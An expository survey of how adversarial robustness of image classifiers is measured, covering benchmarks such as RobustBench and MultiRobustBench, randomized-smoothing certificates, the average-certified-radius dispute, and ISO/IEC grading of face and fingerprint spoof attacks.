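*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) shows how useful these checks are. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 classifiers, eight of them for CIFAR-10. One of the eight, RSE, adds random noise inside the network and averages the resulting predictions. Against NES, an attack that sees only output scores, RSE kept 79.7% accuracy at a permitted change of 8/255, the best result of the eight. But the median change NES needed to fool RSE was 0.293, and according to Carlini and colleagues, noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. NES was evidently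 failing, and Dong and colleagues think this is because the random predictions spoil its estimate of the gradient. A white-box attack cut RSE's accuracy to 23.5%.

Another defence, ADP, combines three networks. The most effective white-box attack in the same comparison reduced its accuracy to 12.2%, but an attack that used only output scores reduced it to 2.4%. By the last check on the list, the white-box curve overstates ADP's accuracy under attack.

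### Real curves that cross

Dong and colleagues plotted two kinds of curve for each classifier. One shows accuracy against the size of the permitted change. The other shows accuracy against attack strength, measured in steps or in queries to the classifier, with the size of the change fixed at 8/255 for L∞ attacks. They argue that a defence broken after 100 steps is more resistant than one broken after 10, even if accuracy ends at zero for both.

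For white-box attacks, the difference between 100 and 1,000 steps probably matters little in practice. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The number of queries can matter more, because an attacker who must send thousands of images to someone else's service may have to pay for them and may attract attention.

The ranking of PGD-AT and TRADES changes as the budget grows. Both are forms of adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Without an attack, PGD-AT is more accurate, at 87.3% against 84.9%. At a budget of 8/255, TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3% under a standard white-box attack. TRADES is still ahead at 0.05, but PGD-AT leads again at 0.15, so their accuracy curves cross at least twice. The crossing at small budgets matters to anyone who expects few attacks. The later one probably matters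 less, because changes of 0.15 approach the size at which people can no longer tell what the picture shows.

Dong and colleagues calculate attack success rates using only the images that the classifier gets right without an attack. By this measure, the attack that reduces TRADES's accuracy from 84.9% to 56.8% has a success rate of 33%, although the classifier gets 43% of all images wrong under that attack.

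Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found an even clearer reversal. They compared small networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods. They report error rates, which are converted here to robust accuracy:

| L∞ budget | Standard training | AT | KW | MMR+AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
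| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Plain adversarial training (AT) ranks first among the four defences at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for CIFAR-10. Yet of 22 papers on the subject from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget, and just five examined a wide range.

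Risse and colleagues also proved that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, they can construct a data set and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second. There is therefore no general guarantee that a ranking at a few tested budgets will hold at the budgets in between. The proof uses artificial data, so it doesn't show that real curves cross often.

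### How large should the budget be?

If curves cross, the defender has to decide which part of the curve matters. The distance between images of different classes sets one limit. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest such pair in several data sets. In L∞ it was 0.88 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits but makes no sense for the signs, because it would let an attacker turn some signs into others.

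Perfect accuracy under attack becomes impossible at a budget of 0.135, half the distance between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels. An attacker with that budget could change both images into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier can give that picture two labels. Other pairs are further apart, so the limit affects only a few images at first.

The choice of distance matters as well as the size. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, worked out when it changes the result. For a linear classifier with weights wᵢ and offset b, the smallest change that takes an image x to the boundary between two classes is

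|Σ wᵢxᵢ + b| / √(Σ wᵢ²) in L2, and

|Σ wᵢxᵢ + b| / Σ |wᵢ| in L∞.

Only the numerator depends on the image, so switching from L2 to L∞ multiplies every image's distance by the same factor. The curve stretches or shrinks but keeps its shape. The factor depends on the weights, however, and so differs between classifiers. As a result, two classifiers' curves may cross under one distance but not the other. Risse and colleagues give an example with two linear classifiers.

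When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the accuracy curve can depend on the norm used to measure the change. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabolic boundary, each at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. Accuracy therefore drops from 100% to zero when the L2 budget reaches 1. The same points lie at various L∞ distances from the boundary, so accuracy falls in steps as the L∞ budget grows.

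Risse and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10. A network trained with MMR+AT to resist L2 changes was more robust at an L∞ budget of 2/255 than MMR-UNIV, which was designed to resist changes under many distance measures at once, but MMR-UNIV was more robust at an L2 budget of 0.1. Both budgets are typical of published tests.

### Why RobustBench uses one budget

By 2020 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) responded with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that fixes the largest permitted change for each data set. The limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, with a separate ranking for 0.5 in L2. The limit for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, is 4/255 in L∞. They took these values from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that an image's true label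 should stay the same.

The leaderboard also fixes the attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

1. A gradient attack that adjusts its own step size and tries to increase the classifier's usual training error.
2. The same attack with a different measure of error, which doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change.
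4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and sees only the classifier's outputs.

None of the attacks in AutoAttack needs tuning, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Croce and colleagues also run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for almost every classifier they tested.

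To keep this automatic test reliable, RobustBench excludes classifiers that give no useful gradient, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Such features often stop standard attacks without making the classifier more robust, as RSE's noise did with NES. AutoAttack also warns the tester if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient attacks have finished. One classifier that triggered the warning had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered it to 7.4%. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy found.

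Testing at a single budget can be reasonable. Developers train most of these classifiers for a particular budget, and Croce and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for testing defences under conditions they were not trained for. Measuring a full curve also takes far more computation, as Risse and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers comparing a new training method with an old one would probably learn more from testing both with the same strong attack at a fixed budget than from 20 curves from 20 different tests.

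But the ranking gives a defender no information about budgets other than 8/255. It also rewards developers for moving the decision boundary only just beyond that distance. Risse and colleagues saw signs of this in networks trained on two simpler data sets with an L∞ budget of 0.1, whose accuracy curves bent at about 0.1.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 66.56% in 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that it had risen to 75.28% by July 2026. The best classifier on the leaderboard is therefore still wrong on about a quarter of the images when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 3% of its range.

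The robust classifier's accuracy without an attack is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel criticises robustness papers for rarely reporting this difference, which determines whether the defence is worth having. Assume that all errors are equally harmful and that the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, as an undefended network did in Dong and colleagues' tests. The robust classifier then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. If an error on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as any other error, this threshold drops to about 0.8%.

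### Proof instead of attack

Certified methods can prove that no attack on a given image will succeed within a given distance. The most popular one for large networks is randomized smoothing, which turns an ordinary classifier into a more stable one. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

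Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the noise falls. This r is the certified radius.

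The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. Before the attack, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations away. A move of size r brings it r/σ standard deviations closer, so the distance reaches zero and the vote is tied when r = σ Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a p of 0.99 gives 1.16.

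This version assumes that all the other votes could go to a single rival answer. If the tester also has a bound q on the probability of the runner-up, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large as the radius from the first version. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes, this can certify an image even when p is below one half. For example, with σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the radius is 0.18.

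The defender has to estimate p from N noisy copies of the image, usually 100,000. The standard estimate is a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ at these settings, because p could be slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 votes agree.

Certified accuracy at r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Its curve lies below the true robust accuracy, while the curve from an attack on the same classifier lies above it. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports certified accuracy curves for several training methods on CIFAR-10. With the simplest method, which adds noise to the training images, and σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 81.3% at radius 0, 50.0% at 0.5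 and zero at 1.0, which is beyond the largest radius that can be certified with this σ. With σ = 1, it is 51.5% at radius 0 and 23.8% at 1.0. More noise extends the curve to larger radii but lowers its starting point, so these curves cross too.

Certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy measured under attack. An L2 radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover every L∞ change of 8/255. The best certified accuracy at that radius in the comparison is about 23%, whereas the top classifier on RobustBench keeps 75% accuracy under attack. The two figures come from different classifiers, and the L2 certificate also covers many changes that the L∞ budget doesn't permit. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the gap comes from weak proofs and how much from attacks that researchers haven't found yet.

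### The dispute over average certified radius

Many papers summarise the certified curve with the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over all test images, counting 0 for any image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the ACR.

They start with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Noise never changes its answer, so p is 1 and the radius grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases. On two equally common classes, this classifier is right half the time and its ACR can be as large as one likes. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 on every image and so gets every vote right. With σ = 1, the results are:

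| Noisy copies per image | ACR, same answer every time | ACR, p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. Above 200 copies, the useless classifier always wins.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ to its radius. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds the same amount, even though it corrects a wrong answer. A developer who wants a high ACR therefore does best by making easy images more secure and giving up on hard ones.

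Sun and colleagues found this pattern in the leading training methods, and then built one that follows it openly. It discards hard images partway through training, gives more weight to easy ones and looks for the noise most likely to cause errors on them. It achieved the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested. These are the results for σ = 0.5, next to the simplest method and CAT-RS, the previous leader:

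| Training method | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The average certified radius (ACR) rises by a third while accuracy at radius 0 falls by more than nine percentage points. Sun and colleagues point out that a face recognition system could have a high ACR and still consistently fail on certain people's faces.

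A supporter of average certified radius (ACR) could reply that the gains at large radii are real. The share of images certified at a radius of 1.5 has tripled, which is valuable to a defender who expects large changes, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made this kind of progress. A classifier that always gives the same answer is also easy to catch by checking its ordinary accuracy, which papers usually report. But these replies rely on the certified curve to correct the average, which is a good reason to publish the curve. Sun and colleagues identified ten papers whose researchers trained or designed their own networks and claimed the best results. Seven of those papers based the claim on ACR without showing an improvement at every radius.

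One proposal is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. If the number of noisy copies varies between tests, the proposed alternative is to report the distribution of p over the test images, because p is a property of the classifier and doesn't depend on the number of copies.

### What a certificate covers

Apart from a small risk of sampling error, no attack within a certificate's radius can change the classifier's answer, however much the attacker knows or spends. Certificates therefore give an upper bound on R, the highest success rate that a class of attackers can reach.

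Each certificate applies to a single image, so certified accuracy on a test set is a guide to new images only if they resemble the test images, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A defender can compute a radius for each new image as it arrives. If the radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the classifier would have given the unaltered image the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because smoothing makes wrong answers stable too. Certifying an image with the usual settings requires running the network 100,000 times.

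The proof also does not cover changes larger than the radius, many of which would not change what a person sees in the picture. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters most of its pixel values, so the L2 distance is usually far larger than any certified radius.

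## Testing image classifiers against many kinds of attack

An attacker can rotate a photograph, add noise to it, warp it, shift its colours or cover it with artificial snow. Each kind of change has its own natural unit, such as degrees for rotation, so a tester can't plot them all on the same horizontal axis.

### From a curve to a surface

If an attacker may add noise up to some L∞ size and also rotate the image up to some angle, robust accuracy depends on two budgets, so its graph is a surface instead of a curve. Each additional kind of change adds another dimension.

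One attacker is clearly stronger than another if he has at least as large a budget for every kind of change. But often each attacker has the larger budget for some kind of change. For example, one may be allowed to add noise of up to 8/255 but not rotate the image, while another may rotate it by up to 10 degrees but not add noise. Some classifiers will resist the noise better, and others will resist the rotation better.

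Five kinds of change at four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a jailbreak can vary in far more than five ways. If each combination describes an attacker, neither attacker is clearly stronger in about 81% of the possible pairs. If the lowest level is zero, a tester who varies one kind of change at a time needs only 16 of the 1,024 combinations.

That shortcut can miss stronger attacks, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They studied an attacker who splits his budget, for example by using half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation. For linear classifiers, they proved that mixing two kinds of noise, such as L1 (which limits the total size of the changes) and L∞, is no more effective than choosing the better one for each image. Mixing L∞ noise with rotation can be more effective. Their experiments with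 neural networks showed the same difference.

They also proved that resistance to one kind of change can rule out resistance to another. In their artificial data set, each input has one strong feature that usually reveals the class and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with the class. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands a small change to every feature, but an attacker can defeat it with a large change to that one. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands the large change but not the many small ones. For the budgets they chose, every classifier has an average error rate of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

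The conflict is milder on real images. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each attack alone.

### Average, worst-case and union accuracy

Let acc(P) be a classifier's robust accuracy against attack P, where P specifies both the kind of change and its size. There are three common ways to combine the results for a list of attacks:

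- **Average accuracy** is the mean of acc(P) over the list. It describes an attacker who picks an attack at random.
- **Worst-case accuracy** is the lowest acc(P). It describes an attacker who picks the most effective attack and uses it on every image. Biometric standards apply a similar rule to spoof detectors.
- **Union accuracy** is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every attack on the list. It describes an attacker who picks the best attack for each image.

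Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy against each of three attacks. Its average and worst-case accuracy are both 80%. If all three attacks fool it on the same 20% of images, its union accuracy is also 80%. If each attack fools it on a different set of images, together they fool it on 60%, and its union accuracy is 40%. If the failures are independent, its union accuracy is 0.8³, or about 51%.

Knowing the classifier's accuracy without an attack narrows this range. A classifier that gets 10% of the unaltered images wrong will fail on those images whatever the attacker does, so each attack can cause errors on at most another 10% of the images. Union accuracy is then at least 60%.

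Tramèr and Boneh consider union accuracy the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker can use a different method on each image. To calculate it, the tester has to record the result for each image, because the three separate accuracies only give a range for it.

### Comparing a classifier with a specialist

An accuracy of 40% is poor against a barely visible change and may be excellent against a severe one. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tried to correct for this by comparing each classifier with a network trained against the attack in question. Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), uses six sizes of each attack:

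UAR = 100 × Σ acc(εₖ) / Σ ATA(εₖ)

The sums run over the six sizes. Adversarial training accuracy (ATA) is the best accuracy that a fixed type of network reaches at size εₖ after training against that kind of attack.

Attack sizes need calibration because a warp of size 4 isn't comparable to noise of size 4. For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues started with a change too small to notice and kept doubling it until even a network trained against the attack fell below 40% accuracy. Across the six sizes of L∞ noise, from 1/255 to 32/255, the accuracy of a network trained against that noise falls from 91.0% to 23.1%. For elastic warping, which stretches the image as if it were printed on rubber, the corresponding accuracy falls from 87.4% to 27.8%.

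Suppose a classifier's accuracy at the six sizes of elastic warping is 80%, 65%, 45%, 25%, 10% and 0%. These add up to 225 and the specialist's accuracies add up to 372.2, so UAR is 100 × 225 / 372.2, or about 60. The same six accuracies against L∞ noise would give a UAR of 56, because specialists do better against that noise.

Kang and colleagues tested 87 networks against ten kinds of attack. Scores against L1, L2 and L∞ noise were highly correlated, so testing all three adds little information. Scores against elastic warping and artificial fog had little correlation with these or with each other. They therefore recommended starting with four varied attacks: L1 noise, warping, fog, and L2-limited changes to the image's compressed JPEG form.

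Training against two attacks at once often worked badly. On new images, a network trained only against L∞ noise had 74% accuracy against that attack, and one trained only against warping had 76% against warping. A network trained against both had 35% against noise and 74% against warping, and another, which differed only in its random starting point, had 47% and 44%. Both of these networks had about 90% accuracy on their training images, so they had overfitted, meaning that what they learned did not carry over to new images. This overfitting occurred mainly when the attacks made large changes to the images.

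### ImageNet-UA and its eight attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper in 2023 and replaced most of the test. The new benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses all of ImageNet instead of 100 of its classes. The group built nineteen attacks that are not simple pixel noise, eighteen of them new. Eight count towards the score, and developers may not train defences on them. They may use the other eleven to tune their defences.

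The formula also changed. The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the plain average of accuracy against the eight attacks, each at one medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study to check that people can still recognise what the images show at this strength. UA2 is easier to understand than UAR, but it no longer adjusts for some attacks being harder to resist than others.

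Resistance to pixel noise predicted the new score, UA2, poorly. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, had 0% accuracy against L∞ noise of 4/255 but a UA2 of 19.2%. A ResNet-50, an older type of network, was trained on this noise and had 38.9% accuracy against it, but its UA2 was 10.0%.

The table shows UA2 for six networks, along with the lowest of the eight results. The last column gives the average without Kaleidoscope, an attack that lays coloured polygons over the image.

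| Network | No attack | UA2 | Lowest of the eight | Average without Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% | 25.1% |
| ViT-base, trained on L∞ noise | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% | 28.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L∞ noise | 76.1% | 22.3% | 2.5% | 25.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% | 15.8% |
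| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ noise | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 11.3% |

DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, leads on UA2. Without the Kaleidoscope attack it drops to third place, because its accuracy against that attack is 46.2%, while the next two networks have 8.1% and 2.5%. Kaleidoscope is no more important than the other seven attacks that count toward UA2 or the eleven that don't.

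One of the paper's main recommendations also depends on a single attack. Kaufmann and colleagues advise training on L2 noise instead of the more common L∞ noise because the L2-trained ResNet-50 scored 13.9% and the L∞-trained one scored 10.0%. But against the JPEG attack, the L2-trained network's accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 6.9% for the L∞-trained one. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, the L2-trained network also scored higher, at 45.8% compared with 41.5%, but the two kinds of network were level after training on a much larger set of generated images.

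The broader conclusion, that accuracy against pixel noise doesn't predict accuracy against other changes, is better supported. For ConvNeXt-V2-large, it still holds whichever single attack is left out.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, kept the comparison with a specialist. Their competitiveness ratio (CR) for an attack P is

CR(P) = 100 × acc(P) / acc*(P)

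where acc*(P) is the accuracy of the best possible classifier for that attack. Since nobody knows this, they use the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained against exactly that attack at that strength, and average it over three training runs. A larger network can do better than the specialist, so CR can exceed 100.

UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, whereas Dai and colleagues' competitiveness ratio divides at each attack strength and then averages the ratios. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy against a weak attack and 5% against a strong one, and the specialists have 90% and 20%. UAR would be 100 × 85/110, or 77, while the competitiveness ratio would be the average of 89 and 25, or 57. The competitiveness ratio therefore penalises a classifier more for failing against strong attacks.

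The benchmark uses CIFAR-10 and nine kinds of attack:

- L1, L2 and L∞ noise
- two attacks on the image's JPEG form
- elastic warping
- StAdv, which moves pixels by small distances
- ReColor, which shifts colours
- an attack limited by LPIPS, a distance that uses a neural network to approximate how different two images look to people

Each attack has 20 strengths, which makes 180 tests for each of 16 defended networks, or 2,880 in all. None of the networks had been trained on more than about 12% of the attacks and strengths in the test.

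The highest average CR was 67.8, for a network trained on three kinds of noise with extra data. The highest worst-case CR was 3.3, for a different network. A CR of 3.3 means the network has at most 3.3% accuracy on its worst attack, since no specialist exceeds 100%. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so Dai and colleagues conclude that every tested defence is worse than random guessing in the worst case.

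A classifier that gives the same answer to every image scores well on worst-case CR, as it does on average certified radius. Its accuracy is 10% under any attack, so its worst-case CR would be at least 10, three times the leader's. Similarly, Dai and colleagues found that networks were close to guessing at the start of training and that their worst-case score dropped as they learned. A worst-case ranking is therefore only useful alongside accuracy without an attack, which the leaderboard also shows.

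The range of strengths also contributes to the low scores. The benchmark tests L∞ noise up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget, and L2 noise up to 2.5, five times the usual budget. At those strengths, it compares a defence trained at the usual budget with a specialist trained for them. Elastic warping and StAdv were in general the hardest attacks for the 16 networks, and the best average CR against warping was only 38.5.

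The most useful result may be that raising the average CR did not reliably raise the worst-case CR. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case. Training on a million extra synthetic images raised the average substantially, but in most experiments the worst case stayed about the same or got worse. The three networks with the best worst-case scores had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, about 72%. Similarly, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that concentrating training on the strongest attacks often reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

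### The stability constant

Dai and colleagues also wanted to know whether a defence fails suddenly just outside the attacks it trained on. A network trained on L2 noise up to 0.50 should not collapse at 0.51. Their stability constant is the largest value of

|acc(P₁) − acc(P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

where P₁ is an attack the defence trained on, a weaker version of it or no attack, and P₂ is any attack in the benchmark. The difficulty s(P) is the specialist's error rate. Only pairs whose difficulty differs by at most 3 percentage points count, and a lower constant is better.

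For networks trained against attacks, the constant ranges from 458 to 5,823. These values are large because the formula divides by very small numbers. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so a constant of 5,823 requires two attacks whose difficulty differs by less than 0.02 points, or fewer than two images out of 10,000. Retraining the specialists would probably change their error rates by more than that, which could change the constant a great deal.

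Among the leaderboards' top entries, the lowest constant, 1.75, belongs to a network that trained on no attacks, so the formula had very few pairs to compare. When Dai and colleagues reduced the 3-point limit to 1 point, this network's constant fell to zero. They recommend comparing only networks that trained on the same attacks. Within those groups, a method designed to improve stability reduced the constant, from 2,310 to 1,801 for L∞ training. To find out whether a defence fails suddenly, a tester could learn more from the accuracy curves for each attack, which are also on the benchmark's website.

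### Attacks missing from the list

An average score depends on which attacks are included and how they are weighted. MultiRobustBench weights nine kinds of attack equally, but three of them are pixel noise, and Kang and colleagues found that scores against these three are nearly interchangeable. The average therefore favours defences trained on noise. A defender who knows how often each attack occurs could use those frequencies as weights, which Dai and colleagues' framework allows. But the weights would soon be out of date, because attackers can switch to whichever attack the new defence handles worst.

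Worst-case and union accuracy need no weights, but they depend on which attacks are tested. Adding an attack can lower but never raise them, so figures from different sets of attacks are not comparable. *S2O* (2026), for example, reports the best union accuracy so far for a training method at two combinations of L1, L2 and L∞ budgets. The result doesn't cover warping, recolouring or other budgets for the same three kinds of noise.

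A high worst-case score would not show that a classifier resists attacks that nobody has listed. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that researchers understand little about which other attacks a defence will generalise to. Keeping the test attacks out of training, as ImageNet-UA requires, gives some evidence of how well a defence generalises. But even if ImageNet-UA's eight attacks were a random sample, a classifier that resisted all of them could still fail against up to 31% of other kinds, at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The eight were in fact chosen for variety and effectiveness, and developers who repeatedly choose the defence with the best score will gradually fit their work to those attacks.

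Some evidence suggests that similar networks share weaknesses. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested many networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns. The same pattern tended to do the most damage across a family of networks, so a tester or attacker who finds the worst attack for one member has a good candidate for the rest. DINOv2 did well both on average and in the worst case, which suggests that average and worst-case robustness don't always conflict. However, these patterns were a much narrower set of attacks than those in MultiRobustBench.

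*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on testing robustness, still ranks worst-case performance against many attacks as the field's most important gap. It bases this ranking on the result from Dai and colleagues rather than on a new test of recent defences. The review attributes the gap partly to the amount of testing required, which for each network grows with the number of attacks times the number of strengths, before a tester tries any combinations.

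## Rating face and fingerprint spoof detectors by attacker level

A phone that unlocks with a face or fingerprint runs two checks. A matcher compares the face or finger with the one the owner enrolled, and a spoof detector decides whether the sensor has captured a live person or a fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on a tablet or a finger cast in gelatin. Banks run the same two checks when a customer opens an account with a selfie and a picture of a passport.

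In biometrics, a presentation attack means using a fake face or fingerprint at the sensor. Researchers can't list every possible fake, but they grade fakes by what an attacker needs to make them, and certification tests use these grades.

### Error rates for each type of fake

The main standard is ISO/IEC 30107-3. Its current edition is the second, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). National standards bodies republish it, for example as *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024) in the Czech Republic.

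Testers first group the fakes into types. Fakes of one type share a production method and differ only in whose face or finger they copy. For each type, the tester calculates the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):

APCER = 1 − (1/N) Σ Resᵢ

N is the number of attempts with that type of fake. Resᵢ is 1 if the detector classifies attempt i as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as genuine. If a detector catches 141 of 150 attempts with paper masks, its APCER for paper masks is 6%. APCER is the attack success rate per attempt against the spoof detector alone. To unlock the phone, the fake must also match the owner. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attempts with one type of fake that the whole system accepts.

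ISO/IEC gives an example of why an average over all types would mislead. Two systems each face ten types of fake, 100 times each. The first catches every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type gets past it every time. Which system is better therefore depends on whether the expected attackers can make that type.

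For an attacker of a given level, ISO/IEC 30107-3 recommends using the worst result:

APCER(AP) = the highest APCER among all tested types with an attack potential of AP or below

Attack potential measures the effort an attack takes. For each level, a detector can be rated by its highest attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of fakes it accepts as real, among all types of fake at or below that level. Each level includes all the easier fakes, so this maximum can't fall as the level rises. It corresponds to the worst-case accuracy of an image classifier, though an attacker who could choose the best fake for each victim might do better still. Testers don't have to report the maximum, but they must report the APCER of every type, so a reader who knows each type's level can find it.

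The corresponding error rate for genuine users is the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). This is the detector's false-positive rate, the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks. A test must report both the APCER and the BPCER, and a report that merges them into one average doesn't conform to the standard. The tester may instead give the BPCER at a fixed APCER. For example, "BPCER20" is the BPCER when the APCER is 1 in 20, or 5%.

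The BPCER depends on which attempts count as genuine. If a vendor counted only attempts made with a perfectly clean finger, the test would miss many of the false alarms that users get in practice. Evaluators must therefore define genuine use for the product's intended setting and justify the definition.

For whole systems, the 2023 edition also introduced a combined figure, the sum of the IAPAR and the share of genuine users the system rejects. In one example, a strict threshold accepts no fakes but rejects 65% of genuine users, totaling 65%. A looser one accepts 41% of fakes and rejects 1% of genuine users, totaling 42%. The sum exposes a system that stops fakes by rejecting almost everyone. But it also gives equal weight to accepting a fake and rejecting a genuine user, which makes little sense for a bank account.

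### Scoring the effort an attack takes

The idea of attack potential comes from Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluator scores an attack on five factors:

- the time it takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the attacker's knowledge of the target
- the attacker's access to the target, or window of opportunity
- the equipment required

An attack gets more points for harder requirements, and the total places it in a band. For biometric systems the bands are minimal, basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high and beyond high. BEAT, a European research project, adapted the scheme to biometrics by adding a factor for access to the victim's face or finger. A photograph from social media is much easier to get than a 3D scan, so an attack that needs only the photograph gets fewer points for this factor.

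The BEAT scheme also scores finding and preparing an attack separately from carrying it out. For example, an expert may need weeks to find a material that fools a particular fingerprint sensor, while someone with the expert's instructions may need an afternoon.

A points total loses information about who could carry out an attack. An attack that takes an amateur two months might receive the same score as one that takes an expert a day with costly equipment.

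Common Criteria evaluators use the bands to limit the effort behind their own attacks. They first measure the detector's error rates with a standard set of fakes. If these are acceptable, they try to build what ISO/IEC 30107-3 calls a "golden fake", one that works repeatedly and takes no more effort than the chosen band allows. One such fake fails the product, however low its error rates. This second stage comes closer to measuring R, the best success rate an attacker could reach, because the evaluator looks for the best attack instead of working through a list.

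### The FIDO Alliance's three levels

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) reduces the BEAT factors to three levels. It leaves out knowledge of the target and access to it, because an attacker can buy the product and study it.

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Face fakes | Fingerprint fakes |
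|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photo, photo on a screen | Printed image of a fingerprint |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video on a screen | Gelatin or silicone cast |
| C | Over a week | Expert | Specialised or custom-made | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face | 3D-printed finger |

An attack's hardest requirement determines its level, so an attack that needs an expert but only ordinary equipment is Level C.

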